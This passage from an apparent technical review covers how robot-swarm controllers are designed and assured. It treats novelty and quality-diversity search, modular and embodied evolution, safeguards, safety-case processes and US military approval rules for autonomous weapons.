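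Reading a controller helps an inspector choose what to test. In the two-area mission, if the swarm splits into two groups of ten, each robot has nine neighbours in its own group. With the original settings, it would then wait almost four days on average before leaving, although the mission lasts two minutes. Smaller groups can get stuck too, because the e-puck counts neighbours up to 70 cm away and the gap between the areas is 40 cm. Three robots on one area should soon leave if each counts only its two companions there, but those near the gap may also count robots on the other area and stay. An inspector who notices this can start simulations with the swarm already split, instead of waiting for random starting positions to produce the problem.

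## Surveying the range of behaviours a swarm can show

Novelty search can find group behaviours that nobody suspected, because it selects controllers whose behaviour differs from everything it has produced so far, whatever their score. By contrast, an inspector who starts a simulation with the swarm already split has to suspect a problem before testing for it. Researchers use novelty search to find good controllers when the score is misleading, and to survey what a given type of robot can do.

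### Rewarding what is new

The designer first chooses a behaviour measure, a list of numbers that describes what the group did in a run. The distance between two such lists, usually the straight-line distance, then stands for the difference between two behaviours. The algorithm keeps an archive of earlier behaviours and calculates the novelty of each new one as

ρ(*x*) = (1/*k*) Σ dist(*x*, μᵢ)

Here *x* is the new behaviour, and the sum covers the *k* behaviours μᵢ closest to it. Controllers with high novelty become the parents of the next generation, as high-scoring networks do in ordinary neuroevolution.

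Suppose the measure has two numbers: the share of robots in the largest cluster, and the average speed as a share of top speed. The archive holds three slow, clustered swarms at (0.9, 0.1), (0.9, 0.3) and (0.5, 0.1). With *k* = 2, a new swarm at (0.9, 0.2) is 0.1 away from each of its two nearest neighbours, so its novelty is 0.1. A scattered, faster swarm at (0.2, 0.5) is 0.5 and 0.73 away from its nearest two, so its novelty is their average, 0.61. Once that swarm has joined the archive, an identical one would score only (0 + 0.5)/2 = 0.25, which pushes the search towards other behaviours.

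Unlike novelty search alone, quality-diversity search keeps the better of two controllers that behave alike. *Quality Diversity Algorithms* describes a common version, MAP-Elites, in which the designer divides the range of behaviours into cells and each new controller competes only with the best one found so far in its own cell. The grid below is an invented example for homing with 20 robots. Each entry is the score of the best controller found so far in that cell.

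| Average speed | Largest cluster: 1 to 6 robots | 7 to 13 robots | 14 to 20 robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 4 | 9 | 17 |
| Medium | 6 | Empty | 11 |
| High | 5 | 7 | Empty |

The algorithm next tests a slow controller with a cluster of 15 robots and a score of 16. It discards this controller, even though it outscores every controller outside its cell, because the cell already holds one that scored 17. It keeps a fast controller with a cluster of 16 and a score of only 3, because that cell was empty. A medium-speed controller with a cluster of 5 and a score of 8 replaces the one in its cell, which scored 6.

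The result is a repertoire, a collection of controllers that each perform a different behaviour as well as possible. According to *MAP-Elites Enables Powerful Stepping Stones and Diversity for Modular Robotics*, a designer can choose a controller from the repertoire before deployment, or the robot can switch controllers as circumstances change. *Evolving a Behavioral Repertoire* (2013) describes a six-legged robot whose repertoire let it walk to every point within its reach after a few dozen short experiments on the real robot.

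### Gathering and sharing a charger

In *Evolution of Swarm Robotics Systems with Novelty Search*, Gomes, Urbano and Christensen applied novelty search to swarms. They used NEAT in simulation, selecting networks for reproduction by either their score or their novelty, and repeated each search 30 times.

In the first task, seven robots that could detect one another only within 25 cm had to gather in an arena 3 m wide. The swarm scored higher the closer its robots finished to the centre of their group. One behaviour measure recorded the average distance to that centre every five seconds, giving 50 numbers for a 250-second run. Another recorded the number of clusters, and a third combined the two.

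Novelty search with the combined measure ended about level with the score-driven search, and did significantly worse with the cluster count alone. But novelty search was faster at the start. The score-driven search spent many generations on robots that stand still or wander at random, which already score reasonably well.

Novelty search also found strategies that the score discouraged. In one, the robots drove to the walls, followed them, and then curved back through the middle, where they formed a loose group. Driving to the walls separates the robots, so early versions of this strategy score badly and a score-driven search drops them.

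The advantage was much larger in the second task. Five robots shared a charging station that could hold only one robot at a time. A full battery lasted 100 seconds at top speed and 200 seconds at rest, and a run lasted 250 seconds, so no robot could survive without recharging. The station charged fast enough to supply all five if they took turns. The score was 0.9 times the share of robots alive at the end, plus 0.1 times their average energy during the run.

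The score-driven search came close to the maximum score in 10 of its 30 attempts, and in another 10 it never produced a controller that reliably kept even one robot alive. Gomes and colleagues found that the failed searches got stuck on two kinds of behaviour. In some, the first robot to reach the charging station stayed there while the others ran out of energy. In others, none of the robots moved much, which raised the score slightly by saving energy but made them unlikely to find the station.

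Novelty search that measured behaviour with just two numbers, the share of robots that survived and the average energy of those still alive, consistently produced swarms in which four or five robots survived. The search could not settle on standing still, because that behaviour counts as new only the first time it appears.

The designers still put much of their knowledge into the search, because those two numbers are nearly the same as the two parts of the score. When they added the robots' average speed and their distance from the station, novelty search did significantly worse. It explored many combinations of speed and distance in which almost every robot died, because speed and distance were easier to vary than the number of survivors.

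Mixing the score back in solved this. One version weighted novelty at 75% and the score at 25%. Another let only controllers above a minimum score reproduce, and in each generation raised that minimum a quarter of the way to the population's median score. With a minimum of 0.2 and a median of 0.4, the next minimum would be 0.25. Both versions found the same broad range of behaviours as pure novelty search and, with the four-number measure, found better controllers.

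### What robots with one sensor can do

A survey uses novelty search without any task in mind. Mattson and Brown (2023), in *Leveraging Human Feedback to Evolve and Discover Novel Emergent Behaviors*, describe one by Brown and colleagues, who wanted to know everything that robots with the four-number controller of Gauci and colleagues could do as a group. Their behaviour measure had five numbers, written by experts:

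- the robots' average speed
- scatter, the average squared distance from the swarm's centre
- radial variance, which shows how much those distances differ from robot to robot
- group rotation, which shows how fast the robots circle the centre
- angular momentum, a similar figure that gives more weight to robots far from the centre.

A ring of stationary robots and a ring of circling ones have the same scatter and a radial variance of zero, so it takes the other three measures to distinguish them. The survey found six behaviours, including milling, in which the robots revolve around the middle of the group. Nobody had known that such simple robots could do this.

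Measures like these take expertise to write and may not suit a different robot. Mattson and Brown therefore trained a neural network to measure how similar behaviours are, partly using pictures of the robots' trails that a person had sorted into classes. With the network, they found 3% more behaviours on average than with the five numbers for robots with one sensor, and 19% more for robots with two.

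To save time, they skipped controllers that seemed unlikely to produce anything interesting, such as those that make a robot move the same way whether or not it detects another. Skipping these controllers is sensible when looking for new behaviours but doubtful in a safety check, because a robot that ignores its neighbours may drive into them.

Mattson and colleagues fitted their simulator to eight small real robots, and they also removed the person from the training of their network. They simulated 6,000 random controllers and reduced the video of each run to three small grey images from its second half. They made two altered copies of each video by cropping and rotating it. The network learned to give the two copies similar lists of 512 numbers, and other videos different lists.

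Novelty search then tried 5,000 controllers, with *k* = 15. A clustering algorithm sorted the results into ten groups and returned one typical controller from each. The team ran this process three times with the new measure, with the five handwritten numbers, and with an earlier learned measure. The table shows how many of the ten returned controllers, on average, produced each behaviour.

| Behaviour | Handwritten measure | Earlier learned measure | New learned measure |
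|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering | 4.33 | 3.66 | 2.0 |
| Following one another in a circle | 0.66 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Spreading out | 0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Nothing recognisable | 5.0 | 4.33 | 5.0 |
| Different behaviours found per search | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.6 |

Only the new measure revealed that the robots could spread out. In a separate test on 500 labelled videos, spreading out was confused with random movement 27% of the time when the handwritten numbers were used. The two are easy to confuse because robots that wander at random also end up far apart.

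The averages are rough because they come from three searches per measure. A survey that relies on a single search can also easily miss a behaviour. Even with the new measure, only two of the three searches found a controller that made the robots circle.

A survey can also include behaviours that real robots don't show. Milling, which the earlier survey found unexpectedly, was one of the two behaviours that appeared in the unfitted simulator but never on the team's real robots. An approver would worry more about a behaviour that real robots can produce and the simulator cannot.

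### Evolving the modules

A repertoire can also supply the building blocks for modular design. Vanilla and Chocolate use only hand-written behaviours, which Ligot, Hasselmann and Birattari (2019) replaced with neural networks in *AutoMoDe-Arlequin*. Arlequin evolves its networks once, without a particular mission in mind, then assembles them into probabilistic finite-state machines. Ligot and colleagues compared it with Chocolate and EvoStick on foraging and on gathering in one of two black areas, and called the results preliminary but promising.

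Hasselmann, Ligot and Birattari (2023) went further with Nata. A quality-diversity algorithm produces a repertoire of networks, and software derives the possible transition conditions from the robot's sensors. Both steps happen once, before anyone specifies a mission. For each mission, Nata then chooses networks as states and connects them with conditions. Hasselmann and colleagues call it the first modular method whose modules are also generated automatically. They apparently exclude Arlequin, presumably because people still decided what each of its networks should do.

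*Automatic modular design of robot swarms based on repertoires of behaviors* (2022) reports tests of Nata, Arlequin, Chocolate and EvoStick in simulation and on physical robots, and the scores were released with it. Kuckling's review lists what appears to be the same study, with 20 e-pucks and three missions: foraging, gathering and sheltering. Hasselmann's doctoral thesis (2023) reports that Arlequin and Nata both outperformed neuroevolution and lost relatively less performance on real robots. Hasselmann examines whether an automatic method can be as robust as one with handwritten modules, but the thesis abstract does not claim that either method outperformed Chocolate, and it does not rank Nata against Arlequin.

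Nata's behaviours contain no expert code, so expert code cannot explain why its controllers transfer better than those produced by neuroevolution in EvoStick. As the bias-variance argument predicts, restricting the search to a fixed set of behaviours seems to help, even when those behaviours are neural networks. How much handwritten code adds remains uncertain, because there is no clear result against Chocolate.

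Nata also weakens the claim that modular controllers are readable, because its behaviours are neural networks that nobody wrote by hand. A Chocolate controller might go from "explore" to "stop" when the floor turns black, while the equivalent from Nata might go from network 17 to network 4. A reader can still follow the transitions, but each state is an unnamed list of weights. An engineer could watch network 17 in simulation and label it "explore", but the label would describe only the situations the engineer had watched.

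One practical advantage of Nata over a single evolved network is that its repertoire stays the same from mission to mission, so engineers could test and label each network in it once and reuse the results.

### How much depends on the measure

All these methods rely on a numerical measure of how different two behaviours are. Gomes and Christensen warned in *Generic Behaviour Similarity Measures for Evolutionary Swarm Robotics* that writing a new measure for each task is extra work and biases the search. They proposed two general measures based on what each robot senses and does. The combined state count divides the sensor and action values into a few levels and counts how often each combination occurs in the swarm. The sampled average state averages the values over all the robots in successive periods of the run.

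Fialho Jesus and Kuckling tested both in 2026, along with two standard ways of comparing lists of numbers, and combined each of the four with four published sets of features. With the eight measures of Alharthi and colleagues, the combined state count was the method that clearly separated flocking from gathering.

This result did not hold when the features were changed. On a scale where 1 means nothing in common, the same method, using the robots' positions and velocities, put the difference between gathering and spreading out at 0.02 and the difference between the two kinds of flocking at 0.08. Fialho Jesus and Kuckling conclude that how behaviours are compared affects the result at least as strongly as the behaviours themselves do.

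They also trained classifiers to identify the behaviour from each set of features. The best classifier was right 49% of the time on new data and the worst 35%, compared with 17% for random guessing among the six behaviours. Each sample covered only half a second, which makes the task hard, and the swarms were simulated points without mass. Longer samples would probably help, but any measure used in a safety check should distinguish a swarm that is spreading out from one that is drawing together.

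If the measured distance between gathering and spreading out is 0.02, a swarm that spreads out gets a very low novelty score once the novelty search archive contains plenty of gathering swarms. The search is likely to drop it, so the final list will not include it.

### The survey as a safety check

A survey can give an approver firm evidence that the robots are capable of a particular behaviour, such as jamming a doorway, at least in the simulator, by turning up a controller that produces it. Finding this out before deployment takes little effort, and a person who tests only the expected behaviours might never see the jam.

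Failing to find a behaviour is much weaker evidence than finding one. Each search by Mattson and colleagues tried 5,000 controllers, which is equivalent to trying between eight and nine values for each of the four numbers, so it can miss a behaviour that needs a narrow range of values. For EvoStick's network, trying just two values for each of the 50 weights would take about a million billion controllers. A longer search helps, but it can't test that many.

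It is also unclear what a complete list of behaviours would contain. Vega and Nowzari (2025), in *Classifying Emergence in Robot Swarms*, argue that a group behaviour is a label that depends on what observers measure and the cutoff they choose. They treat the set of possible behaviours as infinite, and one swarm can show several at once. An approver can therefore ask whether a survey found any swarm that broke a stated limit, but not whether it found every behaviour.

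The measure must then include that limit. All five handwritten numbers describe the robots' speed or their positions relative to the swarm's own centre. A drone swarm circling inside its assigned area would therefore get the same values as one circling in the same way a kilometre outside it, and the survey would count them as one behaviour. The learned measure has a related weakness because its training included rotating the videos by right angles. This trains the network not to distinguish a swarm at the northern edge from one at the southern edge, even if only the northern edge is a border.

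Most surveys also vary the controller, but an approver usually has one finished controller to judge. A search would be more useful to the approver if it kept that controller fixed and varied the starting positions, the number of robots and the sensor faults. For an armed swarm, the measure could include the farthest distance any drone flies beyond the boundary, and a quality-diversity search could keep the worst case in each cell instead of the best. The approver would then see the most serious violations found under different conditions. An empty cell would mean only that the search had not reached those conditions.

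## Letting the swarm keep learning after deployment

Searching for a finished controller's worst behaviour only makes sense if the robots will keep running that controller, and in on-line design they do not. In embodied evolution, the most studied form of on-line design, the robots test, exchange and alter controllers while they carry out the mission, and no central computer decides which ones are kept. *Embodied Evolution in Collective Robotics* (Bredeche, Haasdijk and Prieto, 2017) traces the term "embodied evolution" to a 1999 paper by Ficici and colleagues.

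### The loop on each robot

Every robot repeats the same steps:

1. It runs its current controller. The first one can be random or come from off-line design.
2. It scores itself from its own sensor readings, for example by counting collisions or the items it has collected.
3. When another robot comes within range, the two exchange the settings of their controllers, usually with the scores.
4. After a fixed time, or when its energy runs out, it selects from the controllers it has received, makes a slightly altered copy and starts running that.

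Each controller starts wherever the previous one left the robot, so a good controller may score badly because the robot was already stuck in a corner. One remedy is to test promising controllers again before trusting their scores.

In a simpler version, often called social learning, a robot copies a better-scoring neighbour as soon as they meet. Suppose three robots are looking for a lit area. Each robot has one setting, a threshold, and stops when its light reading exceeds that threshold. The reading is 200 in the light and 40 in the dark. A robot's score is the average of its last ten readings. Each copied threshold includes a small random change.

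| Event | Robot A | Robot B | Robot C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Threshold 120, score 136 | Threshold 20, score 40 | Threshold 230, score 72 |
| C passes B in the dark | 120 | Copies C, now 215 | 230 |
| C reaches A in the light | 120 | 215 | Copies A, now 125 |

Only A starts with a useful threshold. B stands still in the dark, and C never stops but has just driven through the light. The first exchange gives B another wrong threshold, but B now moves and may meet A later. The second exchange gives C a good threshold. If other robots had blocked C in the light for seven of its ten readings, C would have scored 152, and A would have copied the bad threshold. *Morphological computation and decentralized learning in a swarm of sterically interacting robots* (Ben Zion, Fersula and colleagues, 2021) compares this spread of bad settings by lucky robots to fake news.

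Copying can also be a matter of probability. In a model by Jung, Asnacios and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of collective learning in populations of adaptive agents*, when robots *i* and *n* meet, *n* copies *i* with probability

*p* = ½(1 + tanh[α(*R*ᵢ − *R*ₙ)])

and otherwise *i* copies *n*. *R* is a robot's score and α sets how much the difference counts. With scores of 0.6 and 0.4, the better robot is copied 88% of the time if α is 5, but only 55% of the time if α is 0.5, which is close to tossing a coin.

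### Selection by spread alone

Some forms of embodied evolution have no scoring formula. Robots choose at random among the controllers they receive, and a controller survives if its copies keep spreading. Suppose one controller makes a robot roam and meet six others before its time runs out, while another keeps it working in a corner, where it meets two. The roaming controller will leave about three times as many copies, whether or not roaming is useful. After enough rounds, most of the swarm could be roaming even though nobody set that as a goal.

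Designers can steer this process by making a controller more likely to spread when its robot does something useful. Kuckling describes a simulation by Bianco and Nolfi in which 64 robots had to assemble into larger structures and exchanged controllers when they physically connected. Other researchers give each robot a supply of energy that runs down unless the robot does something useful, and replace its controller when the energy is gone.

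Controllers that are scored on a task are still under pressure to spread, because even an excellent one leaves no copies if its robot never meets another. Bredeche and colleagues warn that this pressure can conflict with the pressure to do the task well, for instance when the task is risky. A swarm that has to disperse over a large area would have a similar problem, since the robots that disperse best would have the fewest chances to pass on their controllers.

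If robots score themselves by the items they bring home, they may all head for the largest patch of food and get in one another's way. According to Cazenille, Toquebiau and colleagues (2025), in *Signalling and social learning in swarms of robots*, even a slight mismatch between a robot's interest and the group's can leave the whole swarm with a poor strategy. Calculating each robot's true contribution would mean considering every possible subset of the swarm, over a million for 20 robots. Robots can instead pool their local measurements by radio to estimate how the group is doing. But if the signals evolve, competition between robots can make them less informative.

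### Experiments on real robots

Early embodied evolution typically used fewer than ten robots, mainly to speed up the search for a behaviour that each robot could perform alone. Interest in group behaviour grew from about 2009. Kuckling lists a cleaning task with eight real e-pucks, as well as studies, in simulation and on real robots, in which 9 to 100 e-pucks foraged and 25 to 200 Kilobots gathered. In 2017, Bredeche and colleagues still considered the tasks solved by then to be too simple to be of much practical interest.

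Ben Zion and colleagues let 64 Kilobots learn to gather in a lit spot that covered 6% of the arena and had room for about 50 of them. They put each robot in a 3D-printed shell with flexible legs, which made it about ten times as fast and let it collide with others safely. The robots started with random settings, so some stood still in the dark and others drove straight through the light. Each robot scored itself by its average light reading. This score suits the group's goal because, if the robots mix well, the share of time a typical robot spends in the light is close to the share of the swarm that is there.

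The robots could communicate only within 7 cm, but they kept moving and colliding, so they met new neighbours. Averaged over four runs, the share of robots in the light rose to about 40%, slightly less than in a swarm with the correct threshold programmed in advance. In longer simulations, the share reached about 55% when the shape of the robots' shells made them push into a crowd, but stayed at about 40% when it made them slide along the crowd's edge.

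Kaiser and Hamann ran their surprise-minimising method on four Thymio II wheeled robots in an arena scattered with small wooden cubes. A fifth robot outside the arena created candidate controllers, sent each one to all four robots and combined their scores, so the four robots always ran the same controller at the same time. This is more centralised than embodied evolution. Each candidate ran for ten seconds, and a full run tested 350 of them in about 65 minutes.

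One of the five runs ended early because of connection errors. In the other four, the median accuracy of the robots' predictions reached 0.91. Three of these runs ended with the robots driving in circles and one with them driving backwards. The robots had pushed the cubes out of the way early on, so circling gave them steady sensor readings that were easy to predict. The method therefore worked on real robots as measured by prediction accuracy, but a customer would be unlikely to want the behaviors it produced after an hour of learning.

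Jones and colleagues had nine frisbee-pushing robots learn in the field using on-board simulation. Each robot evolved behaviour trees by simulating the whole swarm, and broadcast its best tree to the others. Every two minutes, each robot loaded the best tree it had. Simulation is much faster than testing on the real robots, and a 16-minute run included more than 190,000 simulated trials.

The score was the frisbee's speed in the required direction, as a share of the robots' top speed of 13 cm per second. Over 20 runs, the final score averaged 0.21 in simulation, but only 0.085 on the real robots in the last two minutes, or about 1.1 cm per second. In four runs, the frisbee was moving the wrong way by then. Jones and colleagues attribute the difference between simulation and reality to chance in 18 of the 20 runs, because it was not significant in any single one of them. However, the real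 score was lower in 19 of the 20 runs, which is very unlikely to happen by chance. A possible cause, according to Kuckling, is that a robot may simulate a swarm whose members all run the same controller, while its real neighbours run different ones and cooperate less well.

Much of the recent work provides theory and equipment. *Kinetic theory of decentralized learning for smart active matter* (2025) models encounters between learning robots much as physicists model collisions in a gas, and its predictions agree well with simulations. Jung and colleagues extended the theory with equations for how the average and variety of the robots' settings change over time. The equations include random changes because selection requires variety. The theory leaves out physical collisions and assumes the robots are evenly spread, so it cannot yet predict what a crowded swarm will learn.

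*Pogobot* (Loi, Macabre and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot 6 cm across that costs about €250 and is meant for experiments of this kind. Two Paris universities use more than 200 of them daily, partly to study social learning. Even so, *Pogosim* recommends tuning programs in simulation first, because testing on the robots takes so much work.

### What the swarm gains

Robots that score a controller where they will use it face no reality gap in the usual sense. A controller that relies on frictionless walls, for example, gets a low score at once. Jones and colleagues lose part of this advantage because their robots still choose controllers in simulation. Learning on the robots also spreads the trials across the swarm, so each robot spends less time on bad candidates.

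The other attraction is that a swarm could adapt to damage or to surroundings that nobody foresaw. Some evidence supports this. Bredeche and colleagues cite an experiment in which a population adjusted to a change in how fast its resources grew back, and methods that let a single robot recover from damage. But they concluded that researchers had paid too little attention to continuous adaptation, even though it is the main reason for using embodied evolution. The three experiments described in detail above show that swarms can learn in the field, but none deliberately damaged a robot or changed the task partway through, so they don't show that swarms can recover when something goes wrong.

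### What happens to earlier tests

Earlier tests stop applying once the robots replace the controller, as they do when a language model rewrites the code during a mission. In the experiment by Jones and colleagues, the nine robots loaded controllers 63 times in each run. The average real score was 0.061 in the fifth two-minute period, 0.033 in the sixth and 0.085 in the seventh. In one run, the score fell from 0.076 to −0.082 between the last two periods. Some of this variation is chance, since two minutes is a short test, but there was no time for a longer one before the controllers changed again.

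At the end of one run, seven of the nine robots had one tree and two had another. Testing each tree in a swarm where every robot has that tree would not show how robots with different trees behave together. For example, if half of a swarm has learned to pass oncoming robots on the right and the other half on the left, each half can do well when tested separately and still block the other in a corridor.

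Evolution that tests every candidate controller on real robots risks damaging them when a candidate is bad. It can also take hours or days, which drains batteries and wears out motors. Starting from a controller designed off-line would avoid the worst early trials, but random changes can still produce a dangerous controller later.

Copying between robots can also spread bad settings. A robot whose light sensor is stuck at its maximum would report a perfect score, and its neighbours would copy its settings. In an armed swarm, an enemy able to imitate the robots' messages could spread bad settings on purpose.

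### Safeguards and how far researchers have tried them

Fixed limits on what a robot may do are the most common safeguard in these experiments. Jones and colleagues placed a collision-avoidance routine above every evolved tree. Kaiser and Hamann's robots turned away from obstacles and the edge of the arena, and also turned when pushing more than about ten cubes. They stopped after driving backwards for nine seconds, because the force sensor could not measure what they pushed while reversing.

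Some swarms then evolved behaviours that relied on these limits. In simulation, some drove backwards until the protection layer stopped them, since a stationary robot has very predictable readings. Others wandered around the arena by repeatedly triggering the routine that turned them away from its edge. An engineer who later adjusted such a limit could change the whole behaviour. The limits also depended on where the sensors were. The edge sensors were at the front, so a robot driving backwards detected the edge only when it was almost completely outside. The researchers therefore added outer walls, and an experimenter stood ready to send robots back.

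Another safeguard is to let the robots learn only a few settings. Ben Zion and colleagues' robots could only wander or stand still, whatever they learned, and their early failures were harmless. One of the Kilobot studies that Kuckling lists tuned only the parameters of an existing gathering controller. If the robots learn a single setting with 256 possible values, an approver could test each value in advance on a swarm whose robots all share it. The approver could not test every mixture of values, because 64 robots have 256⁶⁴ possible combinations.

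Jones and colleagues tried behaviour trees, a form of controller that people can read, and used software to compare the trees, which helped to reduce the amount of reading. In the run they analysed, the software showed that two of the three differently labelled trees in the final population behaved identically. But they did this analysis after the experiment, and nobody could analyse a new set of trees every two minutes while the swarm was working.

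The researchers also logged the robots' movements, the ancestry and simulated score of every tree, and the best trees in full. An investigator could use such a log to trace where a bad controller came from, but it would not stop the controller from spreading. These robots had a Wi-Fi link to a computer, but a swarm out of radio range would have to store its own log, and someone would have to recover the robots to read it.

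The remaining option is to stop the learning and test the frozen controller. Kaiser and Hamann tested the best controller from each run, unchanged, for another 100 seconds. Jones and colleagues tested one finished tree in 100,000 simulations of two robots. An approver would need a long series of trials on the real swarm, which neither study ran. Freezing the controllers also requires a reliable way to signal every robot. A hand-held infrared transmitter can stop or reprogram the Pogobots in front of it, but its range is about 50 cm.

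## Choosing between performance and assurance

The view that choosing a controller to deploy means trading performance against assurance combines three claims, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others. In this view, a neural network offers better performance and a readable controller offers better assurance.

### Whether the tradeoff exists

The claim that networks score higher in simulation is true in some of IRIDIA's experiments.

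The claim that learned controllers also score higher on real robots has much less support. In the same laboratory, they usually scored lower than modular controllers, and the more recent learned controllers have not been compared with modular ones.

A readable controller makes the behavior of a single robot easier to assure, but not, in general, the behavior of the group.

For small robots with simple sensors, then, the evidence favours modular controllers on both performance and assurance, and there is little to trade.

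### Where assurance does cost performance

Modular design has a real drawback when no module fits the task. EvoStick's better performance than Vanilla at forming a connected network may be a mild case. The four-legged robots of Zhang and colleagues steer by depth images, which a state machine with conditions such as "black floor" can't use. People could write modules for depth images, but that takes time, and a customer who needs the swarm this year may have to choose between a neural network and no swarm.

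Safety limits also reduce performance, whatever the form of the controller. In *AERoS*, Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues (2023) propose example limits for a swarm that stores and fetches coats in a public cloakroom. One requires robots within 3 m of an attendee to travel at less than 0.25 m/s. The robots in a later study of the same cloakroom can reach 2 m/s, so near the public they would have to slow to less than an eighth of their top speed.

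### A procedure for choosing

A designer with several finished controllers can compare them in four steps:

1. Set the minimum acceptable result, and the share of runs that must reach it. List separately any limits that no run may break, because a high score cannot make up for breaking them.
2. Estimate each controller's score on real robots and how much it varies from run to run. Real trials are best. A simulated score is a usable substitute for a modular controller but a very poor one for an evolved network.
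3. List what an inspector or a program can check in each controller, and which limits the robot's other software can enforce.
4. Work out which further tests could change the choice, and run only those.

In an invented example, two controllers for robots that deliver items in a warehouse have each run ten times on the real robots. The percentages are calculated on the assumption that the scores follow a bell curve.

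| | Neural network | State machine |
|---|---|---|
| Average deliveries per run | 60 | 50 |
| Standard deviation | 15 | 5 |
| Runs with at least 40 deliveries | 91% | 98% |
| Runs with at least 55 deliveries | 63% | 16% |

If the customer needs at least 40 deliveries in 90% of runs, both controllers qualify, but the state machine falls short in about one run in 44 and the network in one in 11. If the minimum is 55, neither qualifies, though the network is far more likely to reach it. The two are equally reliable at a minimum of 45. The state machine is more reliable below that because its results vary less, and the network is more reliable above it because its average is higher.

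The advice from the fourth step differs between the two minimums. For the minimum of 40 deliveries, the main doubt is whether the state machine is as consistent as it looks. Ten runs with a measured standard deviation of 5 are compatible with a true value between about 3.4 and 9.1. At 9.1, the state machine would reach 40 deliveries in only 86% of runs, and the network would be the better choice. If 30 more runs gave the same standard deviation, the upper end of the range would fall to 6.4, at which the state machine would still succeed in 94% of runs, so those runs are worth doing. Repeating the network's trials is less useful, because even at the favourable end of its range, a standard deviation of about 10, the network would only match the state machine.

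If the minimum is 55, more testing is not worthwhile. The network would need an average of 74 to qualify, which is very unlikely given that its ten runs averaged 60. The designer should revise the design or ask the customer whether 55 is necessary.

The assumption of a bell curve is the weakest part of this calculation. An average and a standard deviation poorly describe a swarm that sometimes fails completely, as one of EvoStick's did in the 2014 experiment. Counting the runs that reach the minimum is safer but requires more runs. Ten successes in ten runs show, with 95% confidence, only that the success rate is above about 74%.

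The third step can outweigh the scores. If the robots must never block a fire door, an inspector can read the state machine and see within minutes that none of its conditions concerns the door. The network may have the same flaw, but finding that out takes longer. With either controller, the designer has to add something that keeps the door clear before the delivery figures matter.

### What assurance processes ask for

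Researchers have begun to specify what evidence should accompany a swarm. Hunt and Hauert published a checklist for safe robot swarms in 2020. Garzón Ramos and Hauert cite it when they argue that swarms working among people and other machines may need measures to protect both sides.

AERoS is a fuller process, which Abeywickrama and colleagues adapted from guidance on assuring machine learning. They needed a new process because the ISO safety standards for robots apply to individual machines and do not cover hazards that arise only at swarm level. AERoS has six stages: defining the scope, setting safety requirements, managing data, designing the group behaviour, verifying it and deploying it. At each stage, the team writes an argument linking its evidence to a safety claim. The six arguments form the safety case, the document that an approver reads.

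The requirements describe the group, and many of them also state how much worse it may get when robots break down. These are some of the examples for the cloakroom:

| Concern | Example requirement |
|---|---|
| Collisions | Fewer than one at over 0.5 metres per second in a day without faults |
| Blocked paths | Fewer than 10% of robots stationary for over 10 seconds away from the delivery site |
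| Motor faults in half the swarm | Less than a 10% increase in the number of stationary robots |
| People | Fewer than ten approaches within 2 m of a person in 1,000 seconds without faults |
| Supervision | One trained person monitors 5 to 20 robots |

A safety engineer reviewed the requirements, and Abeywickrama and colleagues checked all but one of those about performance, adaptability and surroundings in a simulator.

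A requirement can include a number and still be impractical to test. Showing with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of days include a fast collision would take about 300 days without one. Another requirement allows fast collisions to increase by less than 0.1% when a tenth of the robots lose communication. If the swarm normally has less than one such collision a day, this permits less than one extra collision in 1,000 days, which no practical trial could measure. For each requirement, an approver should ask how many hours of operation it would take to show that the swarm had broken it.

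Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous Robotic Swarms*, applied some of these requirements to five robots that search a room for three carriers and bring them to one side. No robot may enter a red zone in front of the fire exit, and no more than one may be in an amber strip around it. The team combined evidence from a mathematical model, 1,000 runs of a simple simulator, ten runs of a more realistic one, and trials with real robots. The more realistic simulator runs the same code as the robots.

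The controller is easy to read. It has three states (searching, picking up and dropping off), each paired with a state for avoiding collisions. None of them deals with the fire exit. The robots wander at random, and the red zone covers about 11% of the floor, so a robot is likely to enter it eventually. A reader can see this gap in the controller, but needs a model or a trial to find out how often it leads to a violation.

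The four kinds of evidence are less independent than they look, because the probabilities in the mathematical model come from the two simulators, averaged over all their runs. The model checker, PRISM, then covers every possible run of the model, but it cannot find a hazard that neither simulator reproduced. Only real trials can reveal such a hazard, and they are the hardest to repeat.

The size of a swarm can also change what a requirement means. In a swarm of five, one stationary robot is 20% of the swarm, so under the rule that fewer than 10% may be stationary, no robot may stand still for long outside the delivery site. In a swarm of 50, four could.

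### What US military approval requires

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, governs weapons that can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required it to review the directive every year after that. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as still pending in late July, and the deadline passed on 3 September, so anyone preparing a submission should check whether a newer text has replaced the 2023 one.

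The 2023 directive has no separate rules for swarms, but several of its requirements are directly relevant to them. Testing must be realistic and include "analysis of unanticipated emergent behavior". It must give sufficient confidence that the weapon will work as expected against an enemy who adapts, and that the weapon will attack only within the time and area the commander intended. If the weapon can't stay within those limits, it must break off the attack or ask an operator. An average score from undisturbed trials would not meet any of these requirements.

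The directive calls for technology that is "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel". The controls must also be easy for trained operators to understand. The directive does not ban neural networks or define what counts as a sufficient explanation. A developer could explain how a network was trained and tested without being able to explain why a drone turned left, and reviewers could reasonably disagree about whether that explanation is sufficient.

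Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again from three before they enter service. One exception is a weapon that attacks only targets an operator has selected, which counts as semi-autonomous, though the testing rules still apply to it. The operator may select a group, such as a particular formation of tanks, so a swarm sent against that formation seems to qualify as semi-autonomous even if the drones divide the tanks among themselves. In urgent cases, the deputy secretary can waive the senior review, but the waiver does not cover the directive's section on testing.

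The rules about changes are the hardest for automatic design to meet. After the first operational tests, any change to the software requires further testing to confirm that critical safety features still work. A new operating state needs its own tests, and a change in how the system moves between states may require testing the whole system again. An algorithm that differs substantially from the approved one needs a new senior review. If a method such as Chocolate assembled a new state machine for every mission, all of these rules could apply each time. A swarm that kept learning after deployment would find them even harder to meet. Reviewers might instead approve a set of modules and every controller they can form, but it is unclear from the directive whether they could do so.

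The Department of Defense also wants weapons that people can reprogram quickly to correct unintended behaviour, but thorough retesting delays the correction. A state machine helps a little, because an engineer can list the states and transitions that have changed. But the list does not show how much the group's behaviour has changed, or how much of the testing to repeat.

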